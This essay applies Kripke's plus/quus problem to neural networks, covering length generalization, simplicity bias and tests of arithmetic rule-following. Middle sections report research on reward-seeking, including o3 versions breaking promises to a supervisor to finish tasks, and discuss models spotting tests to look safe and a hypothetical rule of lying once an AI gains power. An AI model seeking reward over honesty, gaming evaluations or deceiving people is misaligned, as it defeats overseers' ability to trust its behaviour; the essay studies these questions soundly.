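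Lewis and colleagues consider two symmetries. A function is *map-equivariant* if it makes no difference whether we replace elements before or after applying it. For example, adding 1 to every element and then reversing the list has the same result as reversing first and adding 1 afterwards. A function is *filter-equivariant* if it makes no difference whether we delete the elements that fail some test (say, all the odd numbers) before or after. If f has both symmetries, the single example settles what it does with [2, 4, 3]:

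1. Replacing 3 with 4 in the example gives f[2, 4] = [4, 2]. Replacing 2 with 4 gives f[4, 3] = [3, 4].
2. Deleting 3 from [2, 4, 3] leaves [2, 4], which f turns into [4, 2]. So deleting 3 from the unknown output must also leave [4, 2]. The output therefore has one 4 and one 2, in that order.
3. Deleting 4 from the output must leave f[2, 3], which is [3, 2]. So there is one 3, and it comes before the 2.
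4. Deleting 2 from the output must leave f[4, 3], which is [3, 4]. So the 3 also comes before the 4.
5. No other number can appear. Deleting 7s from the input changes nothing, for example, so deleting 7s from the output must change nothing either.

Only [3, 4, 2] meets all these conditions. The quus-like answer [2, 4, 3] fails at step 3 because removing the 4 leaves [2, 3].

Similar reasoning works for lists of any length. Lewis and colleagues prove that, among functions that neither drop nor duplicate elements, only reversal and the function that leaves every list unchanged have both symmetries. The single example [3, 2] is therefore enough to decide between them.

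Without map-equivariance, examples of two-element lists whose elements differ aren't enough to determine a function. Lewis and colleagues describe a function that groups equal elements and returns n² copies of any element that occurs n times. It turns [4, 7, 4, 7, 8] into [4, 4, 4, 4, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8]. But it leaves every list of two different elements unchanged, so on those lists it is indistinguishable from the function that does nothing. Filter-equivariance alone still lets us work out the output for a long list if we know the outputs for all its sublists with two distinct values, repetitions included.

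Addition on strings of digits isn't filter-equivariant, since 5 + 6 = 11 contains a digit that neither number has. A similar condition for sums would be that raising either number by 1 raises the answer by 1. Together with 0 + 0 = 0, this determines every sum, and it rules out quus, because 56 ⊕ 56 is 112 but 57 ⊕ 56 is 5.

But a record of correct sums can't show that a model meets this condition everywhere, because a rule that meets it only up to twenty digits would fit the record too. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their symmetries "could be subject to skeptical regress". Engineers could try to build a symmetry into a network's architecture, so that every function the network can compute obeys it. The restriction would then come from the learning procedure and wouldn't need support from examples. Lewis and colleagues expect such an architecture to be hard to build for deletion, because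 the established techniques are designed for reversible transformations.

### When transformers extend a rule to longer inputs

Standard transformers don't have these symmetries built in, but in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about which rules these transformers would carry over to longer inputs. The theorem concerns an idealised learner that, for each n, is given the target's outputs on all inputs of length up to n/2. The learner picks a transformer that has room for n tokens, reproduces those outputs exactly, and has a complexity score within 1/n of the lowest possible for such a transformer. The score rises with the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of attention between distant positions. Attention is the operation by which a transformer passes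 information from one position to another.

The result applies when a single algorithm computes the target at every length and uses position only in restricted ways. The algorithm can use a token's near neighbours, use positions that repeat in a regular cycle, and count tokens over the whole input, but it cannot pick out a faraway token just by its exact distance. If such an algorithm exists, there is some N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, the learner's transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n, although the learner was given only inputs up to length n/2.

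The proof works much like Gold's list. A limit on the complexity score leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one drops out when the examples reach a length at which it errs. Eventually only correct ones remain. But the theorem gives no practical way to calculate N₀. It also depends on the learner preferring low complexity, which Huang and colleagues assume. They argue that standard training tends to have this bias, and leave the behaviour of actual training for future work.

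The guarantee covers deciding whether a string has more a's than b's and whether its brackets balance, but not adding arbitrarily long numbers. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm of the restricted kind can do such addition, by considering how much information has to pass from the first half of an input to the second. In the restricted algorithms, someone who has the second half of an input of length 2N needs only about log N bits about the first half to finish the computation. Addition requires more than that, because if the second number is 0, the answer is the first number, and all of its digits have to be passed on.

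So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the adding model will succeed, but it doesn't rule that out. The network that generalized from 20 digits to 100 had help from position marks on its digits.

For simpler tasks, the theory predicts the results of real training well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers to recognise 17 simple formal languages (sets of strings), using strings of up to 50 tokens, and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The networks extended the rule to the longer strings for the 13 languages for which the researchers had found a program in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting that stands in for the restricted algorithms. They failed on the other four, which the researchers had proved have no such program. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) adds a fast procedure for deciding whether a language of this simple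 sort has a C-RASP program, and reports the same pattern in new experiments.

One of the languages consists of all even-length strings made up only of a's. It has a C-RASP program only if the program can use positions, so the guarantee applies only to networks that encode position. The examples are the same for both kinds of network, so the difference comes from the architecture.

Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate, in general, how long the training strings have to be, even for C-RASP programs with only two levels of counting. For any limit on program size, there is a length N such that any two programs within the limit that agree on all strings up to length N agree on all strings, but no computable formula gives such an N.

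The proof takes an equation in whole numbers and constructs a program that accepts exactly the strings that encode a solution. If the equation has no solution, this program behaves the same as one that rejects every string. Otherwise, the two first differ at the shortest string that encodes a solution. If we could calculate N, we could check every string up to that length to find out whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

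For transformers that round all their numbers to a fixed precision, as real hardware does, Yang and colleagues find a computable bound on how long the training strings must be. The bound is exponential in the size of the program. Take the rule "accept if there are at least 2ᵖ a's". Writing 2ᵖ in binary takes only p + 1 digits, but no string shorter than 2ᵖ tokens distinguishes this rule from "reject everything". For p = 40, that is over a trillion tokens. So a deviant rule can have a short description and still agree with the expected rule on any record anyone could collect. This is a worst case, and many tasks may need much shorter strings. But the learner in these proofs sees every string up to the given length and fits them all perfectly, which real training does not do.

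### Simplicity bias

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments on a small network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 nodes each and one output. The researchers set its weights at random many times, without any training, and recorded which function it computed each time. Some functions turned up far more often than others. There are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of seven bits, or about 3 × 10³⁸, so the same one would almost never turn up twice if random weights produced them all equally often. All the frequent functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could store their outputs in little space. When the researchers trained networks, the errors on unseen inputs increased with the complexity of the target function.

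The proposed explanation is that many settings of the weights compute the same function, and simple functions have many more settings than complex ones. Training that starts from random weights is therefore more likely to end at a simple function than at a complex one that fits equally well. Suppose that all 20 labels in the five-bit record are 0. Then 4,096 functions still fit, but a network with this bias will tend towards the one that gives 0 everywhere.

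*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2023) shows that the bias disappears in a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. In the extreme case, random weights produce all functions equally often. This is the flat distribution of the no-free-lunch theorems, and a learner that started from it could fit the whole record and still do no better than chance on everything else.

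Mingard and colleagues also discuss an objection from Shah and colleagues, who argued that a preference for simplicity can do harm because a network may rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels and ignore others that would work better in new conditions. Mingard and colleagues accept that this may be an issue but regard it as a second-order effect. Their own question is why such large networks generalise at all. The objection is important if we want to know which rule a network will extend, since the simplest rule that fits may not be the one the engineers intended.

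Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a result from Bayesian statistics to show how a simple solution can beat a more accurate one. Let u and v be two solutions with average losses ℓ(u) and ℓ(v). Let λ measure complexity, so that λ is lower when many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is roughly

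n(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) ln n

Suppose that u's loss is 0.001 higher than v's and its λ is 10 lower. With 50,000 examples, the first term is −50 and the second is about 108, so the simple solution, u, is favored. With a million examples, the terms are −1,000 and about 138, so the accurate solution, v, is favored.

If two rules differ only on numbers of more than 20 digits, they have the same loss during training. The first term is then zero, so the choice between them depends only on complexity, no matter how many sums of up to 20 digits the engineers add to the training data.

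This formula describes a Bayesian learner, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that ordinary training does not necessarily find the most probable weights. Still, experiments give the theory some support. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model's highly rewarded outputs more likely. The theory predicts that an agent will move from simple policies that earn much less than the maximum reward to complex ones that come closer to it. Agents in a small simulated world made this move in sudden steps.

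### Records that fit two rules

Researchers can also test a bias directly by training networks on a record that fits two rules and then seeing what they do where the rules differ. Between 2018 and 2020, Tom McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen did this with English questions. Turning "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" fits both a rule about sentence structure (move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front) and a rule about word order (move the first auxiliary to the front). The rules differ on "The dog that can swim will bark". The structural rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", and the word-order rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The rule a network followed in such cases depended on its architecture, and could vary between runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

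McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen later trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the same examples each time. All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "The judge thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the judge", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

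Reinforcement learning creates the same kind of ambiguity. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Levels with the coin somewhere else would distinguish the two rules, because running right would no longer earn the reward.

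Højmark and colleagues study two rules that are much harder to separate. A model might do what its developers intend, or it might do whatever it predicts will be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. Both rules produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Adding new training tasks may not separate them, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on those too.

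The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes how they took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

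In a late version of the model, the copy trained to expect a reward for finishing broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, and the copy trained to expect a reward for honesty broke it 9 per cent of the time. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 per cent, so the late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed about the grader. The late version already broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before training on the extra documents, so the documents had their main effect when they described a grader that rewards honesty. On 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during the run, while its preferences among users, developers and other authorities changed little.

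Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 and the model discussed above differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why the results differ.

One possible factor is the mix of training tasks. Running to the right earns reward in one game, but working out what the grader will score highly earns reward in almost every task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, with enough variety, reward-seeking becomes dominant even if it starts out very improbable. To make the measurements needed to test such arguments on real models, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a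 mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It quantifies the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common. They report that the framework held up in tests across different models and training pipelines.

The evidence about random seeds in reinforcement learning is weaker. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small chatbot rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as its reward. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some of the models claimed to have human-like feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated nonsense. But the seed also affects which answers a model samples, and those answers and their ratings become part of the training record, so the runs differed in their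 records as well as their seeds. Half of the runs also worded the request to rate an answer differently.

### The sceptic's reply

Suppose engineers come to understand all this well enough to predict, from the record and the learning procedure, that the adding model will answer 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 + 1 correctly. That would exclude the rule about the last twenty digits and the rule that gives 5 as descriptions of what the model outputs. More generally, the record and the procedure together determine which function the network computes on the inputs it can process.

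Kripke's sceptic can accept all of this and still ask what makes the output correct, since the bias explains only why the model produces it. A learning procedure's bias also explains why the game-playing agent runs to the right. If whatever a procedure favours were correct, a network's bias could never cause a mistake. So every rule remains a candidate for the one the model follows, including rules that its outputs sometimes break.

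One might reply that the model follows the simplest rule that fits its record, and that this is addition. But which rule is simplest depends on the language in which we describe the rules. Consider a deviant rule with the sign ⊞:

x ⊞ y = x + y, if x and y both have at most 20 digits  
x ⊞ y = x + y + 1, otherwise

In our notation this rule is more complicated than addition. But people who had grown up with ⊞ as their basic sign would have to define x + y as x ⊞ y if both numbers have at most 20 digits, and as (x ⊞ y) − 1 otherwise. For them, addition would be the more complicated rule. Goodman made the same point about colours. If we take "grue" as basic, along with "bleen" for things that are blue until time t and green afterwards, then the definition of "green" has to mention t.

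Computer scientists have a partial answer, which is to measure the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it. This length depends on the programming language, but between any two general-purpose languages it differs by at most a fixed number of symbols, the length of a program that translates between them. So roughly the same functions count as very complex in every such language. But this doesn't settle whether addition or ⊞ is simpler, because both have short programs, and the fixed number can easily be larger than the difference between their lengths.

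The choice of language is less arbitrary for a network, because its architecture and number encoding make some functions easier to learn than others, however we describe the network. Some philosophers also think that certain properties are more natural than others, and that this helps determine what words mean. But engineers chose the architecture and the encoding, often because they led the network to learn addition, as the position marks did. An encoding with a special mark for the twenty-first digit might instead make ⊞ easier to learn than addition from the same 50,000 sums.

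## What tests can show about the rule learned

Engineers mostly find out what a model does by running it on some inputs, looking at the outputs, and inferring how it will behave on the rest. The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that this inference is never reliable for language models. The essay is an opinion piece for *Scientific American* that summarises Arvan's paper in the journal *AI & Society*.

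### Arvan's argument

Arvan compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity, at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie from then on. Everything that anyone observed before that date fits both. The general argument goes like this:

1. People can give a language model endlessly many inputs, in endlessly many situations.
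2. At any time, researchers have observed only finitely many of these, whether they test the model's outputs or study its internal workings.
3. For every acceptable function, endlessly many unacceptable ones agree with it on everything observed so far and differ from it later.
4. So the observations fit unacceptable functions as well as they fit the acceptable one.
5. So no observations can reliably show that the model has learned the acceptable function.
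6. So nobody can reliably align a model with human values.

In the journal paper, Arvan also argues that the misaligned functions that fit the evidence always vastly outnumber the aligned ones, and concludes that a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned.

This is an epistemic problem. Arvan assumes that there is a fact about which function a model has learned, which Kripke's sceptic questions. The time-limited rival functions work like Goodman's "grue".

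The first four steps are nearly right. The number of possible prompts is finite, not uncountable as Arvan says, because a prompt is a string of tokens from a finite vocabulary and a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. There are still far too many prompts for anyone to test them all.

A network with fixed weights has no clock. The adding model computes its answer from the digits alone, so it gives the same answer to the same sum on any date, and no time-limited rule describes its outputs unless someone changes the weights. A chatbot can respond to the date only if the text it receives contains the date or a clue to it. Testers can put a false date in that text, so in 2025 they could already have checked whether a model started lying when its prompt gave the date as January 2, 2026.

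Arvan's example also has a trigger that is harder to fake, which is power over humanity. No model has ever had it, so nobody has observed a model that does. Testers can simulate control of a power grid, but the simulation may differ from the real thing in ways that a model could pick up. (January 1, 2026 passed without any model gaining such power, so the rule in the example now requires the truth for good. A later date revives the argument.)

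### Fitting the evidence and being probable

The step from 4 to 5 is much weaker. If two hypotheses predict the same observations, making those observations doesn't change the odds between them, so odds of a million to one in favour of the honest function stay the same. Step 5 follows only if the rivals had a substantial probability to begin with, and the number of rivals doesn't show that they did.

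Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.9 to the rule "always tells the truth" and divides the remaining 0.1 among infinitely many rival rules, one for each day on which the model might start lying. Each rival is half as probable as the one for the day before, so their probabilities are 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on. The truthful rule is nine times as probable as all its rivals together, and after ten days without a lie its probability is about 99.99 per cent. The rivals can't all be equally probable, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1.

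These numbers are invented, and others would support Arvan's argument better. If we assign the whole 0.1 to a rival rule under which the model lies only once it has real power, then ten thousand days of honesty without power leave that rule's probability at 0.1. But then the worry is about one specific rule, and we need a reason to think that training might produce it.

Learning procedures don't pick evenly from the functions that fit, and their bias towards simple functions counts against rules containing arbitrary dates. But simplicity doesn't guarantee the intended function. If a description of what people value takes N bits, it is one of 2ᴺ strings of that length, and a preference for short descriptions can't distinguish between them, so the training record has to. Some rival functions are also simple, such as doing whatever the grader rewards. Arvan's conclusion about probability therefore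 doesn't follow from the number of functions that fit, but a model's good behaviour in tests doesn't by itself make the intended function probable either.

### Bridges and people

Steps 1 to 5 apply as much to a steel bridge as to a language model. A bridge can meet endlessly many combinations of load, wind and temperature, and engineers have tested only finitely many. Their results fit the claim that it carries 40 tonnes, but they also fit endlessly many others, including that it carries 40 tonnes only until next Tuesday. If the argument were sound, nobody could know that the bridge will hold next Tuesday. Step 5 would be true if "reliably" meant "with logical certainty", but it would then be equally true of bridges and aspirin, and it wouldn't make alignment the "fool's errand" that Arvan calls it.

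Engineers have a well-tested theory of steel that covers bridges nobody has built yet, while no comparable theory predicts what a large network will learn. Arvan could cite this difference in reply, and it is a good reason to trust tests of networks less. But there are just as many rival functions for steel, so the difference lies in how much people know, and research can reduce it.

Arvan accepts the comparison with people and proposes that models can be "adequately aligned" only in the way that people are, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite. It fits both "people respond to the threat of punishment" and "people respond to the threat of punishment until 2030". If finite evidence can't favour an honest function over its time-limited rivals, it also can't favour Arvan's remedy over a version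 that stops working in 2030.

### Models that recognise tests

Arvan also writes that language models detect when they are being tested and give the answers they predict will satisfy the experimenters. This supports the conclusion better than the count of functions does, because it gives a reason to take one rival rule seriously: "behave well in tests and do something else otherwise". That rule doesn't depend on an arbitrary date, and training could reward it. A model following it would also pass any further tests it could recognise, so passing them is no evidence against the rule. Load tests on a bridge don't have this problem, because a bridge responds to an inspector's lorry as it would to any other lorry of the same weight.

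Some experimental evidence suggests that awareness of testing can inflate a model's safety score. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on texts that describe how evaluations work. Afterwards the models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

The same experiment shows that researchers can measure the effect by comparing models that have and haven't read about evaluations. They can also vary how much a test looks like a test, or examine a sample of ordinary use. Some tests are uninformative because the model recognizes them, but testers can often find out which ones.

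Großmann also cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that, in the worst case, some language models could have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. Someone looking for these prompts would have almost no clues to guide the search. However, the proof uses deliberately constructed models and gives no reason to expect that ordinary training produces them.

The adding model receives only two numbers and a plus sign, so it could behave differently in testing than in use only if the sums differed, for instance if the test sums were shorter.

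### Guarantees from finite evidence

Großmann reports a mathematical result by Agarwal, related to step 5, that finite observations cannot, in general, certify that a system has some property on every input when the inputs are unbounded. For architectures that can run any program, no algorithm can decide such questions in all cases. Großmann, who is not optimistic about alignment, notes that these are worst-case results. They rule out a procedure that works for every system and every property, but someone may still be able to verify a particular system. For example, a programmer can prove that a hand-written addition program gives the right sum for numbers of any length, which no finite set of test sums could establish.

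Random testing gives a weaker kind of assurance. Suppose testers randomly draw 2,000 sums of numbers with at most 20 digits, and the adding model gets them all right. A model that got at least 0.15 per cent of such sums wrong would pass this test at most about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.9985²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model's error rate is below 0.15 per cent, no matter how many functions fit the 2,000 answers. Learning theorists call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test, so it doesn't extend to sums of 21-digit numbers.

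*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) adapts the PAC framework to developers who can check only some of the requirements they care about. Each requirement they check is a proxy with its own examples, measure of error and acceptable limit. The framework concerns how many proxies a learner must see to do well on the wider family. Any guarantee depends on assumptions connecting observed proxies to unobserved ones. Arvan's rivals violate all such assumptions, because Arvan defines them to agree with whatever researchers have observed and to differ elsewhere. For a real model, it is more useful to ask whether we have grounds for a particular assumption, such as that a model that adds 20-digit numbers correctly will also add 21-digit numbers correctly.

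### One or two digits too many

For several real models, that assumption is false. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) start from Kripke's argument and test how models extend rules beyond their training range. For the addition experiments, they took language models pretrained on text and trained each one further on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a fixed length. They then tested each model on 2,000 sums within that range, 2,000 with numbers one or two digits longer, and 2,000 with numbers three or four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The percentages are averages over three random initialisations.

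Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 600 million parameters, is the closest match for the adding model, because its training sums also had numbers of up to 20 digits. It got 76.12 per cent of the sums right within that range, and none right when the numbers had 21 or 22 digits.

Barman and colleagues also tried giving the models help with numbers. A *column decoder* replaces each number in the prompt with a single vector and produces the answer through a separate component, one digit at a time from the right. *Number features* add information about each number's value without changing the text. *Digit marks* label each digit with its place in the number, which makes it easier to line up the columns.

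| Model | Longest training numbers | Help | Within range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | none | 30.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | column decoder | 99.50% | 58.34% | 1.36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | none | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | number features | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | none | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
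| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | number features | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | digit marks | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | none | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | number features | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

Digit marks raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 0 to 72.85 per cent on sums just beyond its training range, although the marks contain no instructions for carrying and no 21-digit sums. Barman and colleagues conclude that the added bias accounts for most of this gain. None of the aids prevented accuracy from falling steeply on sums a few digits longer.

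The researchers also looked for the last digit of the answer inside Llama-3.2-1B using a linear probe, a simple statistical method for reading information from a network's internal state. After plain training on sums, the probe recovered that digit 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With number features, the probe recovered the digit 84.8 per cent of the time, but the model got almost nothing right three or four digits beyond its range. A network can evidently have part of the answer available and still fail on longer sums.

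Barman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different task. They trained small transformers from scratch to report whether all the numbers so far in a sequence were positive. Training sequences had up to 40 numbers, and test sequences had up to 100. Some models learned only the final answers, while others also learned to write out each step, reading a number and updating a running "true" or "false". The second group stayed accurate on longer sequences, but its accuracy eventually collapsed too.

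### Right answers, wrong working

In another experiment, the researchers put the rule for addition in the prompt. The rule uses two numbers A and B, a carry C and an output string O. At each step, the model adds the last digits of A and B to the carry, writes the last digit of the result at the front of O, and drops the last digits of A and B. It repeats this until A and B have no digits left. For 95 + 17, the first step adds 5 and 7, writes 2 and carries 1. The second adds 9, 1 and the carried 1, writes 1 and carries 1. The final carry goes at the front, giving 112. The model had to write down A, B, C and O at every step and then the sum. The researchers used 100 problems at each length.

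Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of the sums right at 5 digits and 39 per cent at 35. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to 0 over the same range. More surprisingly, Qwen3-32B executed the rule correctly in its working for only 24 of its 90 correct sums at 5 digits.

In one case the model had to add 55,900 and 40,560. It dropped the digits of both numbers correctly but wrote a 0 in the output at every step, so its working ended at 100,000. Its answer was 96,460, which is right. Over 1,000 responses at all the lengths tested, it dropped digits correctly in more than 99.9 per cent of steps, but got the carry right in only 49.4 per cent, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own working. (One sentence in an appendix reports no correct executions even under looser marking, which is hard to reconcile with the figure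 of 24. Either way, most of the correct answers came by some other route.)

The rule may still have helped. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B scored 39 per cent with the rule, 26 per cent with only a request for the sum, and 14 per cent with a request for step-by-step working but no rule. So a prompt can improve a model's answers even when the model doesn't follow the procedure in it.

Barman and colleagues found the same gap in geometry. They gave models 500 yes-or-no problems, such as whether three points lie on a line, and stated the criterion in each prompt. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered 80.0 per cent correctly, and 69.0 per cent with a sound derivation. For OLMo-2-0325-32B-Instruct, the figures were 57.4 and 17.6 per cent. The correct answer was "yes" for half the problems, so guessing would get about half right.

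### Finding a formula and using it

Barman and colleagues also tested whether models could extract a general formula from a word problem. They took 214 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and wrote a partner for each with a new story and new quantities but the same structure. In one original, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each.

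The models did three tasks. They solved the partner problem directly. They wrote a formula for the original problem, using letters the researchers assigned to the quantities. For Janet's eggs, the formula is (a − b − c)d. Then they applied their own formula to the partner problem, where the right answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they solved the partner problems directly, at 91.6 and 90.2 per cent. But when they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. Testing only direct answers would not have revealed this difference.

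When the researchers raised the largest quantity in each partner problem to 13 digits, the scores with formulas fell to 43.5 and 30.4 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, although it still wrote the correct formula for more than 85 per cent of the originals. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas in each condition and used them to get 181 right answers with the ordinary quantities and 90 with the large ones.

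The main obstacle with large quantities therefore seems to be the calculation, not the formula. In a control with the same labelled quantities but no formula, Qwen3-32B scored 45.3 per cent on the large numbers, about the same as with a formula.

A simpler test on 190 addition and subtraction problems is harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B gave the right number for 90.0 per cent and the right formula for 64.7 per cent. But equivalent formulas written differently were marked wrong, because only an exact match counted. Some of the smallest models did better on formulas than on numbers when the prompt included five worked examples.

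### From failure to the absence of a rule

These are all open models, small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the largest, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, dates from 2024. For both the recursive rule and the word problems, the researchers switched off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how current frontier models handle long sums. The tested models also couldn't run code. A model that can may use a program that adds integers of any practical length, so the model only has to copy the digits and specify the right operation. A correct answer would then be evidence about the model and the program together, and wouldn't show that the network itself could add numbers of that length.

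Barman and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the failures. They argue that a model that had acquired the rule for addition should keep adding correctly beyond the lengths it was trained on, or at worst become gradually less accurate because of limits on memory and precision. If a model has learned only regularities of its training range, its accuracy should collapse beyond that range, "as the plus/quus problem predicts".

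Kripke's problem is that a finite record fits both addition and quus, so it doesn't predict whether a model will succeed or fail at 21 digits. Barman and colleagues hold that success on a finite number of cases would not establish which rule a model follows. If so, the sceptical argument would stand whatever the models did, and their failures can't confirm it.

The distinction between gradual decline and sudden collapse is still useful, because models differ in which they show. If Qwen3-32B makes slips at a constant rate per digit and gets 90 per cent of 5-digit sums right, it should get about 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, of 35-digit sums right. It got 39 per cent, which is not far below that. People who can add also make more mistakes in longer sums, and nobody concludes that they lack the rule. The same calculation gives 25 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which got none right. Qwen3-0.6B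 should have got more than half of the 21- and 22-digit sums right if it made slips at a constant rate. It also got none, so random slips in a procedure that works at any length can't explain its result.

That network fails beyond its training range, but the problem could be in how it reads long numbers rather than how it adds them. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer sums test both at once and that their probes don't fully separate the two. The digit marks make a reading problem more plausible, because they help with reading and contain no information about adding. Whether a model that fails this way could still mean addition by "+" depends on what determines meaning, and in particular on whether a model's dispositions do.

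The mismatch between answers and working also needs care, because the prompt involves two rules, to give the sum and to reach it by the stated steps. Qwen3-32B's written steps show that it usually broke the second rule. They don't show how it arrived at 96,460, and many procedures compute the same sums. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which procedure it carries out.

### Excluding rivals by name

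A test is most informative when two rules give different outputs for the same input. For the adding model, 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 + 1 is such an input. If the model outputs the ordinary sum, that result excludes the rule about the last twenty digits, the quus-like rule and ⊞ as descriptions of its outputs. It doesn't exclude rules that differ from addition only at 22 digits, and a test at 22 digits wouldn't exclude rules that differ only at 23.

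Testers therefore have to decide which rival rules are worth excluding, and knowing about the learning procedure helps them more than knowing the number of possible functions. In the coin game, for example, someone could have thought of the rule "run right" in advance and tested for it by moving the coin. Random tests can also reveal a rival that nobody has thought of if it differs from the expected rule on many inputs. If it differs at only one of the 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with at most 20 digits, 2,000 sums drawn at random from those pairs have about 2 chances in 10³⁷ of including it. People who type in random sums will almost certainly never encounter it either, but someone who knows the pair can enter it deliberately.

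## Dispositions: what the model would answer

Tests record only the answers a model has given, but the adding model would also have given a definite answer to each sum that nobody typed in. A *disposition* is what a system would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever occur. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Simple dispositionalism uses such facts to answer Kripke's sceptic. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, states the view roughly as follows: a person means addition by "+" if and only if, for any two numerals "m" and "n", the person is disposed to answer a question about "m + n" with a numeral for the sum.

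Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, illustrates the appeal of the dispositional view with an invented word, "karatakai", which people have used for the colour of a certain ripe fruit. One day they see a new shade. Their past use doesn't settle whether the word applies to it, but what they are disposed to call it might. Similarly, someone who has never added 68 and 57 may still be disposed to say 125, which would rule out quus. Kripke objected that people's dispositions cover only finitely many sums, include dispositions to make mistakes, and concern what people will say rather than what they should say.

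### A complete table of answers

Suppose that the adding model's context window has room for 100 tokens, question and answer together, and that each digit is one token. If the weights stay fixed and the software always picks the most probable token, each string that fits has exactly one continuation. The model's dispositions then form a finite, complete table. With ten digits and the signs "+" and "=", there are about 10¹⁰⁸ strings of up to 100 tokens, so nobody could print the table, but anyone can look up a line by running the model. (Rounding differs slightly between machines and occasionally changes which token is most probable. Strictly, the table belongs to the weights together with a way of running them.)

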